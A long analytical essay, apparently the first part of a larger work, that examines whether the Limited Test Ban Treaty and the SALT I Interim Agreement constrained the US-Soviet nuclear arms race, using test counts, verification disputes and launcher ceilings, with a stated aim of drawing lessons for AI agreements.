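# Whether Nuclear Agreements Born of Crisis Constrained the Arms Race, and What That Suggests for AI

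## The crisis, the treaties and what it means to constrain an arms race

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements on nuclear weapons. The best known are the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and the two accords of May 1972 known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Histories commonly trace these agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Yet both governments kept testing underground, and their stocks of long-range warheads grew through the 1970s, so how much the agreements changed is open to dispute. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), on which governments and companies reached new agreements in September 2026 after a summer of incidents.

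### The crisis and the agreements

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American invasion. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island and demanded that the missiles be removed (U.S. State Department, *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*). American forces then moved to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. On 27 October a local Soviet officer shot down a U-2 over Cuba against Moscow's wishes. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, identifies this as the incident that convinced Kennedy the confrontation could not go on. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the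 Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would soon be removed too. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Allison 2022) reports that during the crisis Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

Writers credit the crisis with some or all of the agreements below. Bidgood (2022), in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*, lists the four from the 1960s as the usual set, and Allison extends the list to the accords of 1972.

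- 20 June 1963: the Hot Line Agreement, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies.
- 5 August 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
- 27 January 1967: the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.
- 1 July 1968: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
- 30 September 1971: a pair of agreements to improve the hotline and to reduce the risk of accidental war.
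- 26 May 1972: SALT I, made up of the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A missile carries it, and a launcher (a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine) fires the missile. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, mostly in silos that the other side can find by satellite. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are much harder to find, so they would probably survive a surprise attack and could be used to strike back.

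Early missiles carried a single warhead. In the 1970s both sides fitted many of their missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target, so a count of launchers no longer showed how many targets a country could hit. Missile defences, also called anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, use radars and interceptors to destroy warheads in flight. Each government relied on its ability to retaliate, so if it expected interceptors to stop part of its force, it had a reason to build a larger one.

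### How far the crisis deserves the credit

In the usual account, Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to negotiation because they were frightened by how close they had come to war. Good testimony supports this. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, recalled that after Cuba Kennedy was "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016).

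The dates fit this account less well. The Soviet Union proposed an end to nuclear testing in May 1955. American, British and Soviet diplomats then negotiated in Geneva almost continuously from 31 October 1958 to 29 January 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. They wanted a ban on all tests but could not agree on underground ones, because the Western governments did not trust seismic instruments to distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake.

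The idea of a test ban that exempted underground tests also predated the crisis. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified documents to show that the United States raised it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to stop atmospheric tests and rely on existing means of detection (Kennedy, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*). Their second statement, on 27 August 1962, still named an end to all testing as the goal (Kennedy, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, 1962). NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear Tests* reported the same day that, as a fallback, the two leaders called for a treaty without inspections that would cover the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. This proposal, made seven weeks before the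 U-2 found the missiles, was in substance the treaty of 1963. Khrushchev refused it and, by Burr and Montford's account, went on rejecting any limited ban until the late spring of 1963.

Other confrontations of the period set the talks back. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators had come close to a ban on everything except small underground tests, but hopes of settling it at a summit in Paris that May ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Soviet territory. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev broke a pause in testing that had lasted almost three years. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Bidgood describes eight months of mistrust after the Cuban missile crisis in which progress on arms control was almost impossible, until Kennedy declared in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests.

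Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear diplomacy, reports in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024) that the evidence does not support the assumption that they do. Some crises were not followed by arms control. Where arms control did follow, she argues in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025), it did so because of what the leader already believed. Kennedy had favoured arms control long before October 1962, and the crisis gave him an opening to pursue it. A president who thought that stronger deterrence prevents war might have responded to the same crisis by ordering more missiles. Seaborg's recollection does not really contradict her, since a crisis can strengthen a conviction that a leader already holds, but it does suggest that the archival record of Kennedy's earlier views may understate the crisis's effect on him.

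The crisis deserves some credit for the agreements that followed. Proposals for a hotline had existed since 1954, and the crisis provided the final push, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament. After the crisis, Khrushchev also offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year, which *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, calls "a political concession". But three had been the usual Soviet figure until Moscow withdrew it in late 1961, so the offer restored an old position. Both governments also had reasons unrelated to Cuba to want a test ban: public alarm about radioactive fallout, American fear of a Chinese bomb, and Soviet fear of a West German one. On this evidence, the crisis probably affected the timing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty but had little effect on its terms.

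The connection is weaker still for SALT I. Sharp (2026), in *Three key moments helped build the nuclear order. Time to revisit*, places the start of expert talks on missile defences and long-range weapons at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Formal negotiations opened only in 1969, when neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was still in office. Parity explains this timing better than the memory of Cuba does. In 1962 the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A freeze then would have fixed the Soviet Union in second place. By the end of the decade it had reached rough parity, and both governments could accept a freeze.

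"Crisis-born" is therefore best used for agreements that people commonly credit to a crisis, whether or not the crisis produced them.

### Compliance and constraint

A crisis can lead to an agreement that changes nothing. Constraint is the difference between what states did under an agreement and what they would have done without it. Compliance does not prove constraint, because the terms may require only what a state was already doing.

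Suppose a state has 1,000 launchers with one warhead on each, and without a treaty it would have 1,200 launchers in five years. If a treaty caps launchers at 1,300, the state complies fully but is not constrained. A cap of 1,000 constrains it by 200 launchers. Suppose that under the lower cap the state puts three warheads on each missile and ends with 3,000. If it did so because the treaty stopped it from adding launchers, the result is displacement, meaning that competition has moved from what the treaty limits to what it leaves unlimited, and the state has 1,800 more warheads than it would have had without the treaty. But if the state had planned to put three warheads on every missile anyway, it would have had 3,600 without the treaty, so the treaty prevented 600. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the state's plans, because it builds the same weapons in both.

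*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the best-known statement of the problem. It argues against a group of scholars it calls the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. The article accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion. States seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect someone to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties required little. The article compares the managerial school's reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes as those elsewhere, despite a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money because she hasn't noticed that her orchestras switched to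 easier music.

A simple model of two states, each with tariffs of 100 percent, supports the argument. Both gain if both cut, but either can gain more for a while by cheating, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The bargain holds because each state expects the other to return to high tariffs if it cheats. With the numbers used in the model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should carry over to weapons wherever cheating pays, so that shallow limits need little policing while deep ones need a credible response to violations.

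Some historical evidence supports this. Downs and his colleagues consider the naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it also had the most trouble with violations. That is a single case, and they concede that some late Cold War treaties made deep cuts in weapons without formal enforcement. The selection problem does not depend on either example.

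By a treaty's "depth of cooperation" they mean how far its terms move states away from the course they would have followed with no treaty. This is close to constraint, except that depth concerns what the treaty requires, whereas constraint concerns what states then did. They suggest two stand-ins for the alternative, which nobody can observe, and admit that both are crude: the situation on the day of signature, or the trend in the years before it. In an arms race, the two can give opposite answers. In the invented case above, a cap of 1,000 launchers has no depth by the first measure but removes 200 launchers by the second. They class the Interim Agreement as shallow partly because it froze ICBM launchers at the existing level, which is a judgment by the first measure. Allison, by contrast, maintains that in each of the treaties both nations gave up actions they would otherwise have taken.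 Both claims depend on what the two governments would have done without a treaty, so the fact that they largely kept to the terms cannot show which claim is right.

### What arms control was for

A treaty that did not slow the arms race has not necessarily failed, because its designers may have had other aims. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) set out what became the standard aims of arms control. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, summarises them as avoiding a war that neither side wants, limiting the scope and violence of war if it comes, and reducing the costs and risks of the competition. Ending the rivalry was not one of these aims, and Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, described the new field as "military collaboration with potential enemies".

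The first aim had priority. Jervis explains why using what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, a government that wants peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. The remedy is to make both sides' forces hard to destroy, so that neither needs to hurry, but this can require new weapons. Missile submarines make a first strike less attractive, so someone who cares most about avoiding war might welcome a treaty that lets both sides build more of them, but they are expensive, so someone who cares about cost would object.

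An agreement can thus fully serve one aim without changing the arms race. The hotline may make an accidental war less likely, but it limits no weapons. The clearest benefit of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, less fallout, does not fall under any of the three aims. Governments also have motives that Schelling and Halperin did not recommend. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side as purposes, and describes the Nixon administration as pursuing them together in the ABM Treaty. A symbolic agreement signals goodwill and requires little or no change in behaviour, but it may still be useful if it makes the next negotiation easier.

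To say whether a particular agreement constrained the competition, one has to ask the same four questions of it each time:

1. What did the agreement limit, and in what units?
2. What did it leave open?
3. What did the parties do in the area that it left open?
4. What would they probably have done without the agreement, judging by their plans before signature, the trend up to that date and the conduct of states that stayed outside?

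## The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the tests that moved underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty restricts where countries can test nuclear weapons, but not the number or size of the tests, and it does not limit existing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) lists 45 American tests and nine Soviet tests in 1964, the treaty's first full year in force, all underground. Neither country has tested in the atmosphere since. The treaty clearly changed where the two governments tested, but its effect on the weapons they could build is less clear.

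### What the treaty bans and permits

The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", which includes explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. According to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the negotiators included peaceful explosions because nobody could reliably distinguish them from weapon tests without additional controls. The American delegation had wanted to allow peaceful explosions in the atmosphere if all the parties approved. According to the National Academies' account of the negotiations, *Nuclear Test Bans*, the delegation gave this up once the treaty included an explicit right to withdraw and a procedure for amendments.

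The treaty allows a government to test underground as long as the explosion does not cause radioactive debris to be present outside its own borders, so a test may leak within them. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation [UNSCEAR], 2000) reports that 32 underground tests in Nevada contaminated areas outside the test site. Such a leak complied with the treaty if the debris came down in Utah, but would have violated it if the wind had carried the debris into Mexico.

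The treaty has no expiry date and no provisions for inspection. Each party relies on its own instruments, known as national technical means, to check whether the others are complying. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so any of these three can block one. In January 1991 a conference met to consider extending the treaty to underground tests, but the United States made clear that it would block the change.

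### The dispute over inspections

The Geneva talks on a full ban failed over underground explosions, partly for scientific reasons. An explosion in the air releases debris that other countries can collect and analyse. For a small underground explosion, they usually have only the seismic waves, and many small earthquakes produce similar waves every year. If the readings are ambiguous, someone has to inspect the site.

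The test ban talks began with optimism. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships, with on-site inspection of doubtful events, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.) President Dwight Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations based on their report.

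The American delegation soon undermined the scientists' estimate of what the network could detect. New data from underground tests in the United States indicated that the smallest explosion it could distinguish from an earthquake was about twice as large as they had thought. American researchers also found ways a government could cheat. It could explode a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which by their calculations would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more, making a large explosion look like a very small one. It could also wait for a major earthquake and test while the ground was still shaking. The Soviet delegation regarded these findings as excuses for avoiding an agreement, while opponents of a ban in Washington took them as proof that nobody could verify one.

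Early in 1960 the United States proposed to avoid the problem by banning only underground tests that produced a seismic signal above magnitude 4.75. The threshold was based on the signal rather than the size of the explosion because the same bomb shakes some kinds of rock much more than others. Some events above the threshold would still be ambiguous, and the American delegation estimated that investigating them would take about 20 inspections a year. The number of yearly inspections came to symbolize the whole dispute. The positions below come from the National Academies and FAS.

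| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 inspections a year | A fixed number, to be settled politically |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of unidentified events | 3 |
| November 1961 to autumn 1962 | Fewer than before, with no figure named | None |
| December 1962 to spring 1963 | Eventually 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | A limited treaty without inspections | None |

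A hypothetical example shows how the number of inspections affects the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that instruments record 100 events a year in the Soviet Union that analysts cannot identify, and that ten are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, 20 inspections have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, seven have a 53 percent chance, and three have a 27 percent chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances fall to 20, 7 and 3 percent. On these assumptions, even a small quota might deter a government from conducting a series of tests, but probably not from conducting a single test. Real inspectors would have better chances, because they would visit the most suspicious sites first.

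The calculation also assumes that the suspected country would let inspectors in. By the late 1970s American officials had concluded that they had exaggerated the value of compulsory inspections, because a government that had carried out a secret test would almost certainly refuse entry.

By the spring of 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections and the United States wanted seven. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader proposed it. The military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress opposed any further American concession. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by offering three.

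The gap of two inspections a year was only one of the obstacles to a full ban. The two sides disagreed about the number of unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted eight to ten. They had not settled how large an area the inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams or what would count as a suspicious event. According to the National Academies, it is difficult to judge whether a political decision on the number of inspections would have resolved these matters. Resolving them would have required the United States to abandon the elaborate procedures it had in mind and the Soviet Union to allow much more access than it had shown any sign of accepting.

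A limited treaty made all these questions unnecessary. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, which he said the West would use for spying, and proposed a ban that left out underground tests. Both sides believed their existing equipment could detect tests everywhere else. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, arrived in Moscow two weeks later with instructions to seek a full ban first, but at their first meeting Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Kimball and Boese (2003) cite Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, who said that the Americans telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were the experts on detecting underground tests, and none of them answered. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in ten days.

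### The price of the Senate's consent

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the military's opinion carried great weight with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had opposed a full ban. In June 1963 they told the government that such a ban was incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect or provided for adequate inspection. But in July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, they advised the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that they no longer required on-site verification if a limited ban let underground testing continue.

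Not all the objections from the military were as sober as this. McNamara later recalled an officer's argument that the Soviet Union might cheat by testing behind the moon. But the Chiefs had a consistent concern, which was to keep developing weapons. They did not commit themselves to the treaty until the administration formally agreed to four safeguards:

- a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests;
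- support to keep the weapons laboratories strong;
- the means to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better equipment for detecting other countries' tests.

Kennedy (1963) made these promises public in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, which gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". The first was that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward". Others covered the laboratories, detection and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. He also promised to continue developing nuclear explosives for peaceful uses. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1963) reported that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, had expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming colleagues who feared that the treaty would favour the Soviet Union. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which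 was 14 more than it needed.

Kennedy made his promises before the vote and could not know what the margin would be, though it might suggest that he promised more than he had to. The safeguards committed the government to continued underground testing, and they lasted. A Department of Defense record shows that in 1977, when the government was again considering a full ban, the Joint Chiefs cited them as a reason to continue an "aggressive, comprehensive" underground programme.

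### Counting the tests

About two-thirds of American and Soviet nuclear tests came after 1963, the year of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's yearly counts. The United States carried out 347 tests through 1963 and 683 (66 percent of its 1,030 total) from 1964 until its last one in September 1992. The Soviet Union carried out 221 through 1963 and 494 (69 percent of its 715 total) from 1964 until October 1990.

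These shares make the treaty look worse than it should, because they compare periods of different length. US testing covered 19 calendar years up to 1963 and 29 afterwards, and the average rose only from 18 tests a year to 24. Shorter periods show more clearly what changed.

| Period | American tests | Per year | Soviet tests | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 188 | 23.5 | 82 | 10.3 |
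| 1955–58 | 145 | 36.3 | 65 | 16.3 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 53.0 | 138 | 69.0 |
| 1964–70 | 314 | 44.9 | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1971–84 | 277 | 19.8 | 327 | 23.4 |

The United States conducted 188 nuclear tests in 1951–58, or about 24 a year, and 314 in 1964–70, or about 45 a year. The Soviet Union conducted 65 in 1955–58 and 110 in 1964–70, or about 16 a year in both periods.

Whether testing fell after the treaty depends on the years used for comparison. American testing in 1964–70 was nearly double its level in 1951–58, while Soviet testing was about the same as in 1955–58. Compared with 1961–62, however, American testing fell by 15 percent and Soviet testing by more than three-quarters. The testing pause that began in autumn 1958 skews both comparisons. The 77 American tests in 1958 reflect a rush to test before the pause, and the enormous totals of 1961 and 1962 come from the burst of testing that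 ended it.

The type of test is more informative than the total. The Arms Control Association counts 215 American and 219 Soviet tests in the atmosphere, all by the end of 1963. Subtracting these from each country's total through that year shows that the United States had already carried out 132 tests underground, and the Soviet Union only two.

The large American underground programme predated the treaty. Of the 96 American tests in 1962, about 40 took place in the atmosphere over the Pacific and three in the atmosphere over Nevada, which leaves more than 50 underground. UNSCEAR lists no atmospheric test by any country in 1963, so all 47 American tests that year were underground. In 1964 there were 45. The treaty ended American atmospheric testing, while underground testing continued at roughly its previous pace. The promise to the Joint Chiefs may have prevented a decline, but it did not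 produce an increase.

The Soviet record looks much more like displacement. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty and did so 494 times after it. But it never carried out more than 31 tests in a year after the treaty, compared with 79 in 1962. Whether this counts as constraint depends on Soviet intentions. If the government wanted about 16 tests a year, as in the late 1950s, the treaty did not reduce the number of tests. If it would have repeated the 1961–62 series every few years, the treaty prevented dozens of tests. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty "merely drove" testing underground, which describes the Soviet programme better than the American one.

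Underground testing was good enough for most military purposes. The vast majority of nuclear tests served to develop weapons or study their effects, and both kinds of work continued underground. The United States used underground tests to develop the warheads for the Minuteman III and Poseidon, its first missiles to carry MIRVs, and for Spartan, a long-range interceptor meant to destroy incoming missiles in space. It tested the Spartan warhead under Amchitka Island in Alaska in November 1971, in an explosion of just under five megatons (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons). Soviet designers put MIRVs on their missiles in the 1970s without resuming atmospheric tests. The treaty thus failed to prevent multiple warheads and missile defences, the two developments that gave the SALT negotiators most of their difficulties.

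The US State Department, as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, concluded that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". Kennedy relied partly on a similar premise when he asked the Senate for its consent, citing a report by the responsible government agencies that found American and Soviet tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. He had an interest in reassuring the senators, but if the report was right, neither side sacrificed much militarily by giving up further atmospheric tests.

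### What the treaty stopped

The case that the treaty constrained its parties is strongest for fallout. Atmospheric tests produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance with a half-life of about 29 years that enters food and collects in bone. UNSCEAR reports that the amount measured falling to the ground each year in the northern hemisphere dropped from 97.0 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) in 1963 to 61.3 in 1964, 28.6 in 1965 and 6.2 in 1967, a decline of 94 percent in four years.

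Fallout peaked in 1963, a year without atmospheric tests, because large explosions throw debris into the stratosphere, where it remains for about a year on average. The fall that began in 1964 was therefore a delayed effect of the end of testing in late 1962, before the treaty existed. The treaty helped keep fallout from rising again, as it had after an earlier pause in testing. During that pause, which began in 1958, strontium-90 fallout dropped from 38.9 petabecquerels in 1959 to 9.7 in 1960. Then testing resumed, and fallout rose to a new record within three years. After 1963 it never came close to that record again.

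The average radiation dose to the world's population followed the same course. It peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 by the 1990s. People near the test sites had received far more than these averages. On Rongelap, an atoll some 200 kilometres from the American Bravo test of 1954, the average external dose was 1.9 sieverts, more than 10,000 times the world average for 1963. The yearly dose from carbon-14, which tests also create, declined much more slowly. It peaked in 1964 and had fallen only to a quarter of that level by the end of the century.

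The total energy of the explosions fell as well. UNSCEAR puts the yield of all atmospheric tests at 440 megatons. Its yearly figures add up to 409 megatons through 1962 and 31 afterwards. More than half of the 440 came from 1961 (86.5 megatons) and 1962 (170.4). Underground tests by all countries through 1992 totaled about 90 megatons, slightly more than the atmospheric tests of 1961. The average atmospheric test yielded about 810 kilotons, and the average underground test about 48.

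Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. Missiles that carried several warheads needed smaller ones, so the military had less reason to test very large bombs. A 1974 agreement also limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, which kept yields down in later years. But the treaty must have played a part, because a very large explosion is difficult to contain underground. UNSCEAR lists 25 atmospheric tests of four megatons or more, of which 24 took place before the treaty and one, by China, came after it. The largest was a Soviet test of 50 megatons in October 1961. The largest underground test, also Soviet, had a reported yield between 1.5 and 10 megatons.

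The treaty also prevented research that could not be done underground. In 1962 the United States's Starfish test exploded a bomb of more than a megaton at an altitude of 400 kilometres. It had severe effects that nobody had predicted, including damage to distant satellites. Governments wanted to know more about such effects, since a nuclear war might begin with high-altitude explosions, but they could not reproduce them in a tunnel. Representatives of the weapons laboratories complained to the Senate in 1963 about the technical limits of underground testing. They were arguing against the treaty and may have exaggerated, but their complaint is evidence that the treaty required the laboratories to give something up.

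Both governments might have stayed out of the atmosphere without a treaty. The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1963, and in June Kennedy had promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing. But the previous informal pause had lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union ended it with a surprise announcement, began testing within two days and carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days. The Joint Chiefs also insisted on being ready to resume testing. When Kennedy presented the treaty to the public in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he contrasted it with a "unilateral moratorium" and called it a "specific and solemn legal obligation". The record supports the distinction, since both governments abandoned the pause in 1961 but kept to the treaty for the rest of the Cold War.

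Countries outside the treaty also give some indication of what might have happened without it. France and China refused to sign, and UNSCEAR's yearly figures show 63 atmospheric tests after 1963, all of them French or Chinese. France already knew how to test underground, having carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria in the early 1960s. It then moved its programme to the South Pacific and went back to testing in the atmosphere until 1974. France's position differed from that of the superpowers because it was developing larger weapons than it had tested in Algeria and had to build a new test site, but it still chose atmospheric testing when it was free to test underground.

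The treaty probably prevented a good deal of atmospheric testing. Ten more years of testing at the average 1951–62 rate would have added about 340 megatons to the 409 already detonated in the atmosphere. The rate might well have fallen, but even a fraction of those 340 megatons would have produced substantial extra fallout.

### Newcomers and outsiders

Kennedy also hoped the treaty would make it harder for other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty came into force, and was not bound by it. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, accepts that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' race but argues that it helped slow the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. A country can build a simple bomb without many tests, but Rhodes thinks a newcomer could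 hardly develop powerful warheads light enough for a missile without testing.

It is hard to say how much this mattered. Many of the countries that people worried about most signed the treaty. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a summary on the website Atomic Archive, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the signatories. India still tested underground in 1974, and Pakistan did so in 1998, as the treaty permitted. The extra cost may have delayed or discouraged other programmes, but Rhodes's remarks give no figures for it, and countries had other reasons to hold back.

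The treaty's effect on where newcomers tested is easier to see. Every country known to have begun testing after China has tested only underground, with one possible exception. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded what looked like a nuclear flash over the southern oceans. No government has officially confirmed a test, but the Arms Control Association describes strong evidence from independent experts that it was an atmospheric explosion, probably by Israel in cooperation with South Africa. If so, two parties to the treaty took part in violating it and went to some trouble to hide the test, which they would have had less reason to do if atmospheric testing had still been normal.

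### Whether the treaty weakened the case for a full ban

The most serious criticism of the treaty is that it made a full ban harder to achieve. Fallout had made testing a public health issue, and parents with no opinion about the strategic balance could still object to radioactive milk. According to this argument, ordinary people lost their main reason to care about tests once the fallout was gone, and the governments could continue underground with little opposition. The National Academies and Kimball and Boese both make this criticism, although neither regards the treaty as a mistake.

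The evidence in both accounts is mostly the order of events. Public opposition had helped to bring about the talks of 1958 and to keep them going after every breakdown. After 1963 there was little serious effort to negotiate a full ban until 1977. This fits the criticism, but neither account cites opinion polls or counts of protesters to show that the public lost interest because of the treaty. In the same period, American and Soviet diplomats, who had limited time and political capital, turned to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then to SALT. A decline in public concern may have helped cause this shift or merely accompanied it.

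Diplomatic pressure continued. Countries without nuclear weapons saw continued testing as a sign that the nuclear powers were not keeping their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they criticised the United States and the Soviet Union for it at review conferences in 1975 and 1980. In December 1982 the United Nations General Assembly called for steps towards negotiations on a full ban by 111 votes to 1, with 35 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against and did not change its policy. The governments pressing for a ban cared about testing for reasons that had little to do with fallout. Pressure from voters at home might have had more effect, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty was most likely to reduce that kind of pressure.

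Defenders of the treaty reply that nobody could have obtained a full ban in 1963. The evidence for this is strong, and the realistic alternative that summer was no treaty. Khrushchev had refused even one inspection, the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban without adequate verification, and an agreement on the number of inspections would still have left the procedures unsettled. The limited treaty passed the Senate with 14 votes to spare, but it had the Chiefs' support. A full ban would have had to pass without that support or win it by offering the Chiefs something other than the underground programme.

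This reply answers only part of the criticism, which also concerns the years after 1963. The record before 1963 gives little reason to expect that continued fallout would have forced the governments to resume negotiations in 1965 or 1968 and compromise. Public alarm peaked between 1958 and 1962, and it helped produce negotiations, a pause in testing and finally a treaty against fallout. It did not bring the two sides to agree on inspecting underground explosions, a subject on which the militaries had strong views and the public had no particular view. Keeping up the pressure would also have required people to go on breathing and eating the fallout, which is hard to defend as a strategy when the benefit was so uncertain.

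The safeguards probably did more lasting harm to the prospects of a full ban than the loss of public attention did. They committed the American government to funding the weapons laboratories and the test programme, which strengthened the institutions that had most to lose from a full ban. The laboratories had already opposed a full ban before 1963, but the safeguards gave opponents a government policy to defend. When President Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations in 1977, the laboratories strongly opposed him, and the Joint Chiefs could appeal to promises Kennedy had made 14 years earlier.

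## The SALT I Interim Agreement and the growth in warheads

The Interim Agreement, which President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already replacing single warheads with MIRVs, and the Soviet Union began doing the same in 1974. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, which presents Soviet records, Pavel Podvig (2008) reports that the number of modern Soviet ICBM launchers rose by 8 percent between 1972 and 1985, while the number of warheads on them increased almost fivefold.

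### What the agreement froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but let them finish those already under construction. It also froze submarine launchers at the number in service or under construction on the day of signature, though it allowed some replacement of old launchers with new ones. The agreement came into force on 3 October 1972 and ran for five years.

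| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers after replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The ICBM figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and the submarine figures from the agreement's protocol. The historian Stephan Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) puts the Soviet total at 1,607 ICBM launchers, a difference of 11, which is too small to matter here. The agreement itself names no number for ICBMs, so the total depended on how analysts counted silos under construction. The Defense Department's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, lists 744 submarine launchers for the United States, which is probably a mistake because the protocol states 710.

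Each submarine launcher above the starting number had to replace an older launcher on land or at sea. The Soviet Union could add 210 modern submarine launchers if it dismantled 210 older launchers. The United States started with 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union with about 2,358.

The Nixon administration accepted this gap because the United States was ahead in other ways. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a paper attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, cited the American lead in warheads and the roughly 450 American B-52s, compared with about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Limits on launchers could also be verified, because each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. The agreement forbade both sides to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

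The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy or bombers, and it allowed each side to replace its missiles with newer ones in the same silos. According to the briefing notes, about 280 of the B-52s would be able to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each, or up to 5,600 in all, none of which would count against the American allowance.

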